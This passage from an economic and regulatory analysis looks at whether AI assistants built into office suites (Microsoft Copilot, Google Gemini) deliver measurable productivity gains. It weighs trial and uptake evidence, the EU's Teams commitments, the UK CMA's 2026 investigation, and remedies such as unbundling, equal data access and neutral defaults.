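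The gain is probably small for Microsoft today. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries now go through Auto, which picks the model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that this makes models compete for every prompt. Because Microsoft can move its requests so easily, it is unlikely to pay any one supplier a large markup. Moving work to its own models may still save money, but mainly because those models are cheaper to run.

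Google already owned both Gemini and Workspace when it charged $20 for the add-on, so its January 2025 price cut cannot have eliminated a double markup. Customers who had bought both saved money because Google changed its prices, not because of integration.

### A randomised trial with measured time

The case for improvement therefore rests mostly on what people can do with the AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to a random half of its participants for six months. The researchers used activity records that Microsoft's programs already collect, instead of asking workers to remember or estimate how long tasks took.

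Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the paper's latest version, puts the average saving at about 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, across everyone offered a licence. The roughly 80% who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved around two hours.

People still quote an older figure of 3.6 hours from the May 2025 version, which counted as users only people who opened Copilot in at least half the weeks. The average effect on everyone offered a licence was nearly the same then, at 1.3 hours. To get a figure per user, the researchers divided that average by the share of workers who became regular users because of the licence, which works out to about 36%. This credits regular users with any time that occasional users saved. The estimate for everyone offered a licence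 is the safest to quote because that group was chosen at random.

At 1.4 hours a week, a licence frees about six hours a month. An employer paying the $30 list price would break even if each hour were worth $5, which is far less than an office worker's wage. However, the trial measured time in Outlook, not the value of what people did with the time they saved. Participants answered about as many email threads as before, and the researchers found no clear change in the number or kind of tasks they did. In the May version, workers with a licence also gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", but the researchers defined this as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, so it would tend to rise whenever people spent less time in Outlook.

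Copilot did not shorten meetings, although participants used it most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. Firms could buy only 300 licences each at the time, and the typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. A company that gives it to everyone might therefore see larger effects, though the trial showed no clear difference between workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues.

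Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms. It is reassuring that the researchers published several results that do little to sell Copilot, but the firms had all volunteered to try it early, which may have inflated the measured gains. The selection of workers may have had the opposite effect. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier Microsoft report on the same experiment, most firms kept their highest-priority staff out of the trial because participants had only an even chance of getting a licence.

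### The British government's trials

The UK government ran a larger test of Copilot, with 20,000 licences across departments including the Home Office and the tax authority (UK Government, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*). *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that participants said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is more than two hours a week, which looks close to the Microsoft result, but it covers every kind of task and relies on people's own estimates.

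The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating organisations, had its own staff evaluate 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), gives a reason to doubt the 26 minutes. Licence holders took an average of 72 actions with Copilot in the three months, or 1.14 per working day. If other departments used it about as much, each action would have had to save 23 minutes, which is plausible for summarising a long report but hard to believe for a short email.

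The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, and 300 returned usable ones. Participants recorded how long each task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted time as lost if the person had thrown the result away or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours.

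The evaluators also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without, and marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Saving per task in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4.0 |
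| Data analysis | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5.0 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and those with Copilot may have been worse at Excel. Still, the comparison shows how self-reported savings can mislead. The diaries recorded a saving of 12 minutes per email with Copilot, while the observers found 13 seconds. Copilot users finished presentations sooner, but their slides were much less accurate, so measuring time alone would have made a worse result look like a gain.

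The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, but productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the team collected little data on it. The finding therefore doesn't prove that Copilot doesn't work, though news reports have sometimes treated it as proof. Of those who kept diaries, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. Neurodivergent staff were more satisfied than others, and a user with a hearing disability said it made meetings less tiring. A time study would miss these benefits. However, 82% of the diaries came from people who had volunteered for a licence, and the department left value for money to a separate assessment.

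All of these trials tested Copilot when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Dillon and colleagues updated their paper in 2026, but the work it describes took place in 2023 and 2024. Copilot now uses much stronger models and can carry out multi-step tasks, so the poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are probably out of date. The same models have also improved ChatGPT and Claude, so Copilot's improvement alone doesn't show that users gain more from having AI built into the suite.

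### How many organisations pay

Sales show whether employers think the gain is worth the price. Microsoft published its first figure for paid Copilot seats in January 2026. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers, excluding household plans and people who use only Copilot Chat. By July the number had doubled to more than 30 million, about 7% of commercial subscribers according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. The firm added that many customers get 20% to 40% off, so they pay $18 to $24 instead of $30.

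Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot in October. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million.

The total number of seats is a poor guide to how many people could use an assistant. One large British organisation, whose name the CMA removed from its submission, *Response to the CMA’s Invitation to Comment*, has about 160,000 Microsoft users but only about 13,000 knowledge workers. If it bought Copilot for every knowledge worker and nobody else, its uptake would be 8%. Few organisations have such a low proportion of office staff, but 7% of all seats could be well over 7% of the people who would find Copilot useful.

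Google has no comparable figure, because every customer on a plan that includes Gemini pays for it. Microsoft told the CMA that Gemini had more than 900 million monthly users, but that number covers Google's AI app for the general public and doesn't show how many Workspace customers use Gemini in Gmail or Docs. The best public indication of what businesses would pay for is still Google's own count that about 1% of Workspace customers had taken up generative AI when it was an add-on (Step 3).

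### How many people use it

Estimates of active use differ widely. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) cites an industry report that only 20% to 30% of paying users open Copilot in a given week. In the Microsoft trial the share was 38%, ranging from 9% to 75% across firms. It was 64% at the Department for Business and Trade, where most licence holders had asked for a licence. The large British organisation reports "very high active usage" once staff have a licence, but gives no figure.

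Nadella said in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. Engagement may mean how often people use Copilot once they have started, which would leave out idle licences. In October he said that daily users had risen nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft did not give the starting number.

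The company was less positive in private. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* describes a leaked memo in which the head of Copilot, Jacob Andreou, told his staff that the product had to "earn the right to exist". An investigator should ask for the usage figures behind that memo, broken down by employer and by task. In the Microsoft trial, where people worked was a much better predictor of use than the kind of work they did. Low use at one firm may therefore reflect poor training or cautious managers more than a poor product.

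Even accurate usage figures would be a poor measure of quality when the assistant is free. Suppose an employee thinks Copilot Chat is worth $8 a month to her and a rival's assistant is worth $20, but the rival charges $15. She is $8 better off with Copilot Chat and only $5 better off with the rival's assistant, so she uses Copilot Chat even though she considers the rival's more than twice as good. If Copilot Chat cost $5, she would switch. The large British organisation describes managers making much the same comparison when they weigh the full cost of an outside tool against something "already included" in the company's Microsoft contract.

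Paid licences are better evidence, and they weaken both sides' arguments. About 93% of Microsoft's commercial seats had no paid Copilot licence in July 2026. Rivals could still sell an assistant to the organisations with those seats, so the paid licence had not shut rivals out of most of the market. But if Copilot reliably freed six hours a month for useful work, for $30 or less, it is hard to see why so many employers had not bought it. They may have doubted the savings or been unable to use the time.

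Neither inference stays reliable for long when the number of seats doubles in six months. Low paid uptake also doesn't show whether the free Copilot Chat or Gemini in Workspace excludes competitors.

### Which assistant workers prefer

Workers' choices are better evidence of quality when they already have access to several assistants. Recon Analytics, a market research firm, surveyed more than 150,000 people in the United States. Futurism's *Abandon Ship* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the share of paying Copilot subscribers in the survey who preferred Copilot fell between July 2025 and January 2026. These subscribers already had Copilot, so its price can't explain why some favoured something else.

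The survey is evidence against two claims: that Copilot's place inside the suite guarantees its success, and that integration makes it the best assistant. But a subscriber may prefer ChatGPT for planning a holiday or explaining a tax rule and still use Copilot to find an old email. A more useful survey would ask about particular office tasks and whether the employer allowed ChatGPT to read company mail.

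Estimates of total users are less relevant. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower that Copilot had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, Gemini 82 million and ChatGPT 440 million. Such estimates generally come from apps and websites, so they probably miss people who use Copilot inside Word or Outlook. They also include many students and households who never had to choose an assistant for work.

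### Would an outside assistant have done as well?

Suppose Copilot saves the average worker 1.4 hours a week. Microsoft can claim that as a benefit of building AI into the suite only if the worker would have saved less time with another firm's assistant that could read the same emails and files. Otherwise the gain comes from AI in general, and rivals could have supplied it too.

Neither the Microsoft trial nor the department's evaluation tested this. Workers without a Copilot licence in the Microsoft trial were free to use ChatGPT, so the measured saving is what Copilot added to whatever tools workers already had. That is mildly encouraging for integration, but the researchers could not see who used other tools, and ChatGPT in 2023 generally could not search a company's mailbox.

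Users value having the AI close to their work. One civil servant in the department's trial preferred Copilot to her existing accessibility software because it was "embedded in your applications". The large British organisation says that moving content between Microsoft's programs and other firms' tools means extra sign-ins and copying and pasting, and that its staff consider some competing AI tools stronger for certain tasks but harder to integrate. If the staff are right, part of Copilot's advantage comes from access that Microsoft controls and not from a better assistant. However, this is one customer's impression, given without measurements.

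ICLE argues that large platforms have not turned their data into a decisive advantage over AI start-ups, and cites the success of ChatGPT. This is persuasive for training data, but less so for the work context that an office assistant needs (Step 4). The argument could also count against Microsoft and Google, because if owning the suite gives them no great advantage in AI, users may benefit only modestly from having the suite's owner supply the assistant.

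A field trial could settle the matter. An employer would randomly divide its staff into four groups and pay for all the assistants, so that price did not affect the choice. The first group would carry on as before. The second would get Copilot with a Claude model selected. The third and fourth would get Claude from outside, the third with the ordinary access that Microsoft Graph provides and the fourth with the same access to work context as Copilot. The last three groups would all use the same version of the model, as in the 100-question test in Step 4. That test could show in advance whether the fourth group's access matched Copilot's.

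Suppose that, compared with the first group, Copilot saved 1.4 hours a week, outside Claude with ordinary access saved 0.6, and outside Claude with equal access saved 1.3. Better access would then be worth 0.7 hours, and having Microsoft supply the assistant would add only 0.1. The trial would need to be large. Judging by the precision that Dillon and colleagues achieved for email, a comparison of two groups of about 3,200 workers each could reliably detect a difference of roughly half an hour a week, which is enough to confirm the 0.7 but not to tell 0.1 from zero. The evaluators would also have to grade the quality of work samples without knowing which assistant had helped, since the civil servants' slides showed that faster work can be worse.

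After six months, the employer could give everyone equal access to both assistants, with equally prominent buttons, and record which one people kept using for each task. This would capture benefits that task times don't measure, such as less tiring meetings.

A government department could run such a trial, since several have already run large ones, but it would need Microsoft's cooperation to give the fourth group equal access. Microsoft's usage records would be a less expensive source of partial evidence. In April 2026, Microsoft removed Copilot Chat from Word and Excel for unlicensed business users, who could still open it as a separate app. The records should show how many did so. If most kept using it in the app, the button in Word was a small convenience. A sharp fall would be harder to interpret, because people might have relied on the button or never cared much for the assistant, so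 an investigator would also have to ask them what they used instead.

If Claude, as an outside assistant with equal access, matched Copilot, Microsoft could still cite the convenience of one contract and one support desk, but it could not use the hours saved to justify giving rivals worse access. If Copilot still performed much better, users would lose that advantage under an order to separate the assistant from the suite.

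## Step 7: Choose a remedy, or none

The completed case most similar to AI in an office suite concerns Microsoft Teams, a meeting and chat program. Microsoft included Teams in its business suites from the start, so companies that wanted Word and Outlook got Teams too. Slack, which sells a rival chat program, complained to the European Commission in 2020, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. The commitments that ended the case are the obvious model for an AI remedy, though parts of them fit AI badly.

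### What the Commission found about Teams

The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. The German videoconferencing firm alfaview filed a second complaint. In June 2024 the Commission sent Microsoft its preliminary view, summarised in the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. The Commission considered Microsoft dominant worldwide in online productivity applications for professional use, and thought it had been tying Teams to those applications since at least April 2019. Every suite customer got Teams without having to choose it, and rival tools worked less well with Outlook and Word, which added to Teams' advantage.

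The Commission's final decision, which the anonymous provider of AI services quotes to the CMA, rejects the argument that customers who disliked Teams could use Slack as well. Most customers "tend to centralise on one product over time", and because Teams was already installed and seemed free, they were likely to settle on it rather than pay for another subscription. Rivals cut their investment and gave up some groups of customers. The Commission also concluded that the tie protected Word, Outlook and the other core applications as part of a "defensive leveraging strategy", which is the motive that Carlton and Waldman describe (Step 5). No court has tested these conclusions, because the case ended without a finding that Microsoft had broken the law.

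In its account of the proposed commitments, Microsoft (2025) instead traces Teams back through Skype for Business and Lync to Office Communicator in 2007. This is again the feature reading, in which Teams was the latest version of something the suite had included for more than a decade.

### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft began selling some suites without Teams in 2023, but the Commission thought this too little. In May 2025 Microsoft offered commitments, and the Commission asked competitors and customers for their views. It made a stronger version binding on 12 September 2025. The main terms are:

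- Microsoft sells its business suites without Teams at a lower price, with a minimum difference between the two versions. After the consultation it raised the difference by 50% for some suites.
- Customers with long licences get repeated opportunities to switch to a version without Teams.
- Rival tools get effective interoperability with certain Microsoft products. Rivals can also put the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside their own products, and place their products prominently in Microsoft's.
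- Customers can export their Teams messages for use elsewhere.

The terms on interoperability and data last ten years, and the others last seven. An independent trustee monitors them and mediates disputes, which can then go to fast-track arbitration. If Microsoft breaks any of these terms, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without proving the original case.

Microsoft also promised not to give larger percentage discounts on suites with Teams than on suites without it. Such discounts could erase the price difference between them. If a suite costs $14 with Teams and $12 without it, a 15% discount on the version with Teams alone lowers its price to $11.90.

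The European Commission's published draft also covers "successor or substantially equivalent" versions of the listed suites, so Microsoft could not avoid its terms by renaming them. It excludes the cheaper suites for frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, though Microsoft chose to keep selling those without Teams.

### Little evidence yet of the effect

The commitments have been binding for less than 15 months, and there is little public evidence of what they have changed. Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints after the consultation, apparently preferring these terms to several more years of argument. Google (2026), which sells its own meeting and chat tools, told the CMA, without giving figures, that Microsoft's changes are not enough to restore competition and that the European process came after the market had tipped.

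It would be useful to know how many customers took a suite without Teams, and how many of those then paid for another tool. The trustee reports regularly to the Commission, so some of this information may exist. An organisation that has kept its meetings, channels and files in Teams for six years may stay whatever the discount, so low take-up would be hard to interpret. Take-up among new customers would be a better test.

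### How far AI resembles Teams

AI that comes with the suite most closely resembles Teams. Workspace customers get Gemini without choosing it and save nothing by declining it, much as Microsoft's customers once did with Teams. Copilot Chat is similar, but customers have always been able to avoid paying for the separate Copilot licence by declining it.

Chat programs are more useful when colleagues and clients use the same one, which helps explain why customers settled on Teams. An assistant that summarises one person's mail works equally well if the person at the next desk uses a different one. In the Microsoft trial described in Step 6, there was no clear difference between workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues. The market for assistants should therefore tip towards a single supplier more slowly than the market for chat, although customers feel just as strongly that they have already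 paid. Agents that a whole department shares may restore some of the network effect.

The largest difference between Teams and AI is cost. Serving one more Teams user costs Microsoft little, so the Commission could not simply derive the right price difference from Microsoft's costs. AI has a running cost to start from, but it changes quickly. Suppose a regulator sets the price difference at $5 for seven years because that is what the average user's requests cost. If costs fall by 92% in 20 months, as OpenAI's once did (Step 5), the requests soon cost 40 cents, but customers who want the AI still pay $5 extra. If users move instead to agents that make ten times as many calls, and the price per call stays the same, the $5 covers only a tenth of the $50 cost. A fixed amount was workable for Teams, but a price rule for AI needs a formula and frequent review.

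Teams was also a separate program with one main function, so Microsoft could supply the suite without it by leaving that program out. AI is in the email program, the spreadsheet, the search box and the meeting notes. An order to sell a suite "without AI" has to specify whether the suite can keep its spam filter, spelling checker and search results ranked by a model. Microsoft's Classic household plan shows that separating Copilot from the rest of the suite is feasible, but not that the boundary between them would stay the same for seven years.

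Exporting data is also less useful for an assistant than for chat. A customer moving to Slack can export its old messages once, but an assistant needs continuing access to new mail, so a single export would be out of date within a day. The interoperability terms are therefore a better precedent than the data-export terms.

### The CMA's investigation

The CMA began its investigation on 14 May 2026 and published two figures that day for the number of people affected. Its press release gives "more than 15 million commercial users", while its invitation to comment gives more than 20 million UK users who rely on Microsoft's business software every day. The second figure is better to cite because the invitation attributes it to analysis of Microsoft's own data. It also fits the same document's estimate of 20 to 30 million users for the productivity software alone. In October the CMA counted organisations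 instead, and Salvador reports a figure of more than one million.

To designate Microsoft, the CMA must find substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, looking at least five years ahead. Designation changes nothing by itself, but it lets the CMA impose a rule called a conduct requirement. The CMA does not have to prove past harm first, which the Commission would have had to do in the Teams case. However, the rule must have a permitted aim, be effective and proportionate, and go through public consultation. The CMA can also make a pro-competition intervention, which requires a separate investigation and a finding that competition has suffered.

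On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA found Microsoft had a "strong position" in every activity it examined, and attributed this to the barriers customers face when switching. The CMA had reached no conclusion on AI, and will examine whether customers can freely choose the best tools and whether other suppliers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the CMA plans this further work before it takes any action, so a rule about AI is unlikely to come with the designation.

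Besides AI in productivity tools, the CMA's roadmap lists cloud licensing, interoperability, security software, and communications and collaboration applications. The last item suggests that the CMA does not consider the Teams problem resolved in Britain. Microsoft applies the European terms there by choice, and the CMA cannot enforce them.

The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. Much of the argument was about cloud licensing, meaning what Microsoft charges customers who run its software on Amazon's or Google's servers. EconoTimes reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, cited an estimate that Microsoft's terms cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The same case covers AI in office suites, but the estimate doesn't measure its effects. The CMA must decide on designation by 13 February 2027.

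### What each side wants

Microsoft opposes designation. In its response to the October proposal, it argued that commercial success is not proof of entrenched power. Its argument most relevant to remedies, made in its June submission, is that small businesses and public bodies often want one supplier for everything, that other customers can buy the core applications separately, and that every large software firm now builds AI into its products because customers expect it. The last point has some force. If the CMA stopped Microsoft from including AI while Google kept including Gemini, some customers might choose Workspace because of the rule.

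Google wants such a rule, though its first priority is cloud licensing. In June it asked the CMA to "explicitly restrict Microsoft from bundling new AI tools" into its dominant applications, and to add safeguards against evasion. Google itself bundles Gemini with Workspace. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since competition law often forbids dominant firms from doing things that smaller firms may do. But Google would gain customers from the ban, so the CMA should give its request less weight.

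The anonymous AI provider puts access first. It wants outside assistants to get the same work context as Copilot, and Microsoft's own AI to use only public interfaces. It also wants to end Copilot's favoured place on the screen and ban tying or bundling AI with the suite. It insists on formal rules, citing the €561 million fine that the Commission imposed on Microsoft in 2013 for failing to show millions of Windows users a browser choice screen. But Microsoft's commitment to show that screen was already binding, so the episode is better evidence for close monitoring than for preferring rules to promises.

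Megan Kirkwood and eight academics, in their *Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*, want Microsoft to sell the parts of its productivity software separately and to publish its interfaces on equal terms, with notice of changes. They are more cautious than the companies about Copilot, calling the danger of entrenchment "one to monitor carefully rather than one that has yet crystallised". Part of their evidence is weak. They cite reports that less than 3% of paying users actively use Copilot, which is far below every estimate in Step 6 and may be a misreporting of the share of Microsoft's customers who pay for it. Copilot also had 20 million subscribers when they wrote, and passed 30 million within weeks. Their caution was still reasonable, because more than nine in ten commercial seats had no paid Copilot licence in July.

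ITIF opposes designation. It argues that ordinary competition law can deal with tying, and cites the Teams case as proof. But the tie had lasted more than six years by the time the commitments became binding. ITIF also writes that Britain, and the EU before Brexit, had brought no significant case of this kind against Microsoft "for decades", which is hard to reconcile with the browser fine. It argues more convincingly that a designation covering five activities makes it easier to regulate practices in which nobody has shown a problem.

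### Rules in the United States, Germany and the EU

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a wide antitrust inquiry into Microsoft, including its cloud licensing and AI. The FTC normally keeps such inquiries confidential until it sues or settles, so this one can't guide the choice of remedy. The CMA did not include the inquiry in its May list of foreign measures to study.

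Germany's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft has "paramount significance" across markets. The authority can now prohibit certain practices without treating each product separately, but the decision does not restrict Copilot. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers two Microsoft services, Windows and LinkedIn, so its rules on defaults and self-preferencing do not apply to the office suite. Kirkwood and colleagues think this has limited what the Commission can do about Microsoft's products as a group. Britain may therefore be the first to write a rule for AI in office software.

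### A version without AI, and its price

The simplest remedy is an order to sell the suite without AI as well as with it. This addresses the harm from tying, which is that customers who prefer another assistant still have to pay for the supplier's. Users lose little, because those who like the combination can keep it. The supplier has to maintain and support two versions, and may pass part of that cost on to customers.

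The order fails if both versions cost the same, as happened with Windows and its media player (Step 2), so it needs a minimum price difference. Choosing the amount is difficult. Take the company in Step 3 with 25 heavy users among 100 staff. Each heavy user costs $7.04 a month to serve, which averages $1.76 across all 100. If the price difference is $1.76 and the company moves everybody to the version without AI, it saves $176 a month, which is what a rival would spend to serve the 25 heavy users. If it moves only those 25, it saves $44, which is too little to cover the rival's costs. A price difference based on average cost therefore helps rivals win whole organisations but not single departments.

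Charging for AI by use would avoid the averaging, since a customer's bill would fall whenever its staff used another assistant instead. Microsoft already charges this way for Cowork. But metered bills are harder to predict, and people may hesitate to use the AI.

A minimum price difference also doesn't fix either price. Suppose a supplier sells a suite with AI for $14 and has to offer a basic version without it for $2 less. It can charge $12 for the basic version, or it can charge $14 for that version and raise the price of the suite with AI to $16. Either way, customers who prefer a rival's AI save $2 by choosing the basic version over the suite with AI. But if the supplier raises the price, customers who want its AI pay $2 more than before, and the rest still pay $14. The regulator could prevent this by capping the price of the basic version, but it would then be setting the price of office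 software.

Setting the difference too high is another danger. If the AI costs the supplier $1 and the difference is $5, the rule protects much less efficient rivals and harms users who like the supplier's product.

A ban on bundling, which Google proposes for Copilot, goes further by also forbidding the combined offer. Suppose a user values an assistant at $10 a month. She gains $8 if it adds $2 to her subscription. If the supplier has to sell it separately and charges $20, as Google once did, she goes without. Competition might lower that price, but she loses out until it does. An order to offer both versions gives rivals most of the opportunity that a ban would, while letting users keep the cheap bundle.

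### Equal access to work context

An access rule requires the supplier to let outside assistants read and search a customer's data as effectively as its own assistant can, if the customer agrees. It suits cases where a rival loses because its assistant cannot find the right email. The main risk for users is security, since more firms will handle confidential mail, so the rule should keep the approvals and logs described in Step 4. The supplier may also invest less in search if it has to share the results, though it would still earn access charges.

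"Equal" is hard to enforce without a measurement. The 100-question comparison in Step 4 could serve as a compliance test if it had more questions. If two equally good assistants each answer about 80% correctly, their scores on 100 questions can differ by about 11 points by chance. With about 500 questions, that difference falls to five points.

The rule can also fail on price. Kirkwood and colleagues would require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. In digital markets, they write, this requires transparent negotiation, objective criteria and equal treatment of similar firms. The standard works better when someone defines in advance which objective reasons justify different terms, because otherwise the supplier can call almost any difference justified.

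The CMA could adopt a narrower rule that requires Microsoft to keep Work IQ open to customers without a Copilot licence and to give notice before it raises the charges. This would impose very little burden, since Microsoft already sells access on those terms.

### Public interfaces only

The AI provider's boldest proposal would require Copilot to access customers' data through the same public interfaces as everyone else. The provider borrows the idea from a decision on Apple, in which the Commission describes it as an efficient and automatic way to guarantee that outsiders' access works. If a public interface were slow, Copilot would be slow too, so Microsoft would have a reason to fix it. The regulator also wouldn't have to judge every complaint about a missing function.

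Users would wait longer for some improvements, because Microsoft would have to document an interface and make it safe for outsiders before Copilot could use it. This requirement would be especially awkward for an experimental feature that changes every week. Giving Copilot a short head start, perhaps six months, would reduce the delay, but six months is a long time for rivals to wait in AI.

The rule also needs a limit on charges. At the charge in Step 4, a company whose assistant makes 200 calls a day pays $3.67 per user per month. If Microsoft tripled the charge, a rival's costs would rise by more than $7 per user per month. The same charge would formally apply to Copilot, but the money would go from one part of Microsoft to another.

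Microsoft could also move a function out of Copilot and into Outlook. If Outlook prepares a digest of each thread and Copilot only displays it, an inspector has to decide which program did the work. Kirkwood and colleagues conclude from the Digital Markets Act that interoperability duties need technical monitoring from the start.

### Neutral defaults

A rule on defaults addresses the advantage of being the first assistant people see. A choice screen like the one for browsers would suit offices poorly, because an employee who picks Claude still needs an employer who will pay for it and an administrator who will connect it to the mailbox. It makes more sense to let the administrator choose once, and to give the chosen assistant the button and pane that Copilot would otherwise have. The Teams commitments on prominent placement are a precedent.

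Users would lose little, apart from some confusion when the assistant in Word behaves differently from the one in the manual. The rule fails if the chosen assistant cannot read what is open on the screen, because few customers will choose a poor tool even if its button is prominent. The rule may also change nothing, since most administrators might leave Copilot where it is. They might do so because they like it or because Copilot Chat costs them nothing, and the rule would provide no way to tell which.

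### No action

Doing nothing is right when the AI is cheap to include, rivals can access the data and customers can decline the AI. Users then keep every benefit they now get. The risk is that regulators act too late if harm appears, as the Teams case showed.

A regulator can reasonably adopt a cheap rule on evidence that would not support an expensive one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss of rival assistants would cost users £50 million a year. If an access rule would certainly prevent that loss and costs £5 million a year, it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 10%. A stricter unbundling rule that is equally effective but costs £30 million a year needs a chance above 60%. If each rule had only an even chance of working, the access rule would need a chance above 20%, and the unbundling rule would cost more than it was expected to save even if the loss were certain.

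Accepting voluntary promises is a middle course, and the CMA has said it may do so when they work faster than formal rules. It tried this with cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft announced changes in March 2026. By October, the CMA thought further action could improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Promises can be a useful start, but the regulator needs to say in advance what would make it intervene, such as the return of the Copilot licence condition.

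### Which remedies need two products

| Remedy | Harm it fits | Cost to users | How it fails | Must the AI be a separate product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without AI | Paying for an unwanted assistant | Small; two versions to support | Same price for both, or an unclear line around "AI" | Yes in a tying case |
| Minimum price difference | Rivals cannot match a near-zero price | Those who want the AI may pay more | Wrong amount, or costs change | Yes in a tying case |
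| Equal access to work context | Rivals search mail and files badly | Security risk; perhaps less investment | High charges, or no measure of "equal" | No |
| Public interfaces only | Private advantages for the supplier's AI | Slower new features | Functions move into the suite; high charges | No, but it needs a technical boundary |
| Neutral defaults | Being seen first | Some confusion | The rival works badly, or nobody changes | Not in law, but rivals must do the same job |
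| No action | None, or harm smaller than the cost of a rule | None now | Rivals leave before anyone intervenes | No |

A competition authority that alleges tying must show that the AI is a separate product before it can order either of the first two remedies. The CMA does not have to show this, because a conduct requirement depends on the firm's designation instead. But it would still find it hard to show that it is proportionate to order Google or Microsoft to sell email without three-word reply suggestions, when hardly anyone wants to buy those suggestions elsewhere.

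Access rules avoid most of this argument, because a rival assistant needs the customer's mail whether Copilot is a feature of Outlook or a separate product. An authority can therefore set access rules covering Copilot Chat and agents, whose classification is most uncertain, without first deciding whether they are features or separate products.

The best remedy varies by item. The paid Copilot licence is already optional, so a price rule would add little, and a remedy would do better to target access to work context. The complaint about Copilot Chat is mainly about its position, which a rule on defaults would address. A price difference would do less, since light use may cost only a few tens of cents a month. The Teams remedy best fits Gemini in Workspace, because customers have no cheaper plan without it. But such an order would first need evidence that Google has market power in office suites,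 and the CMA's case covers only Microsoft.
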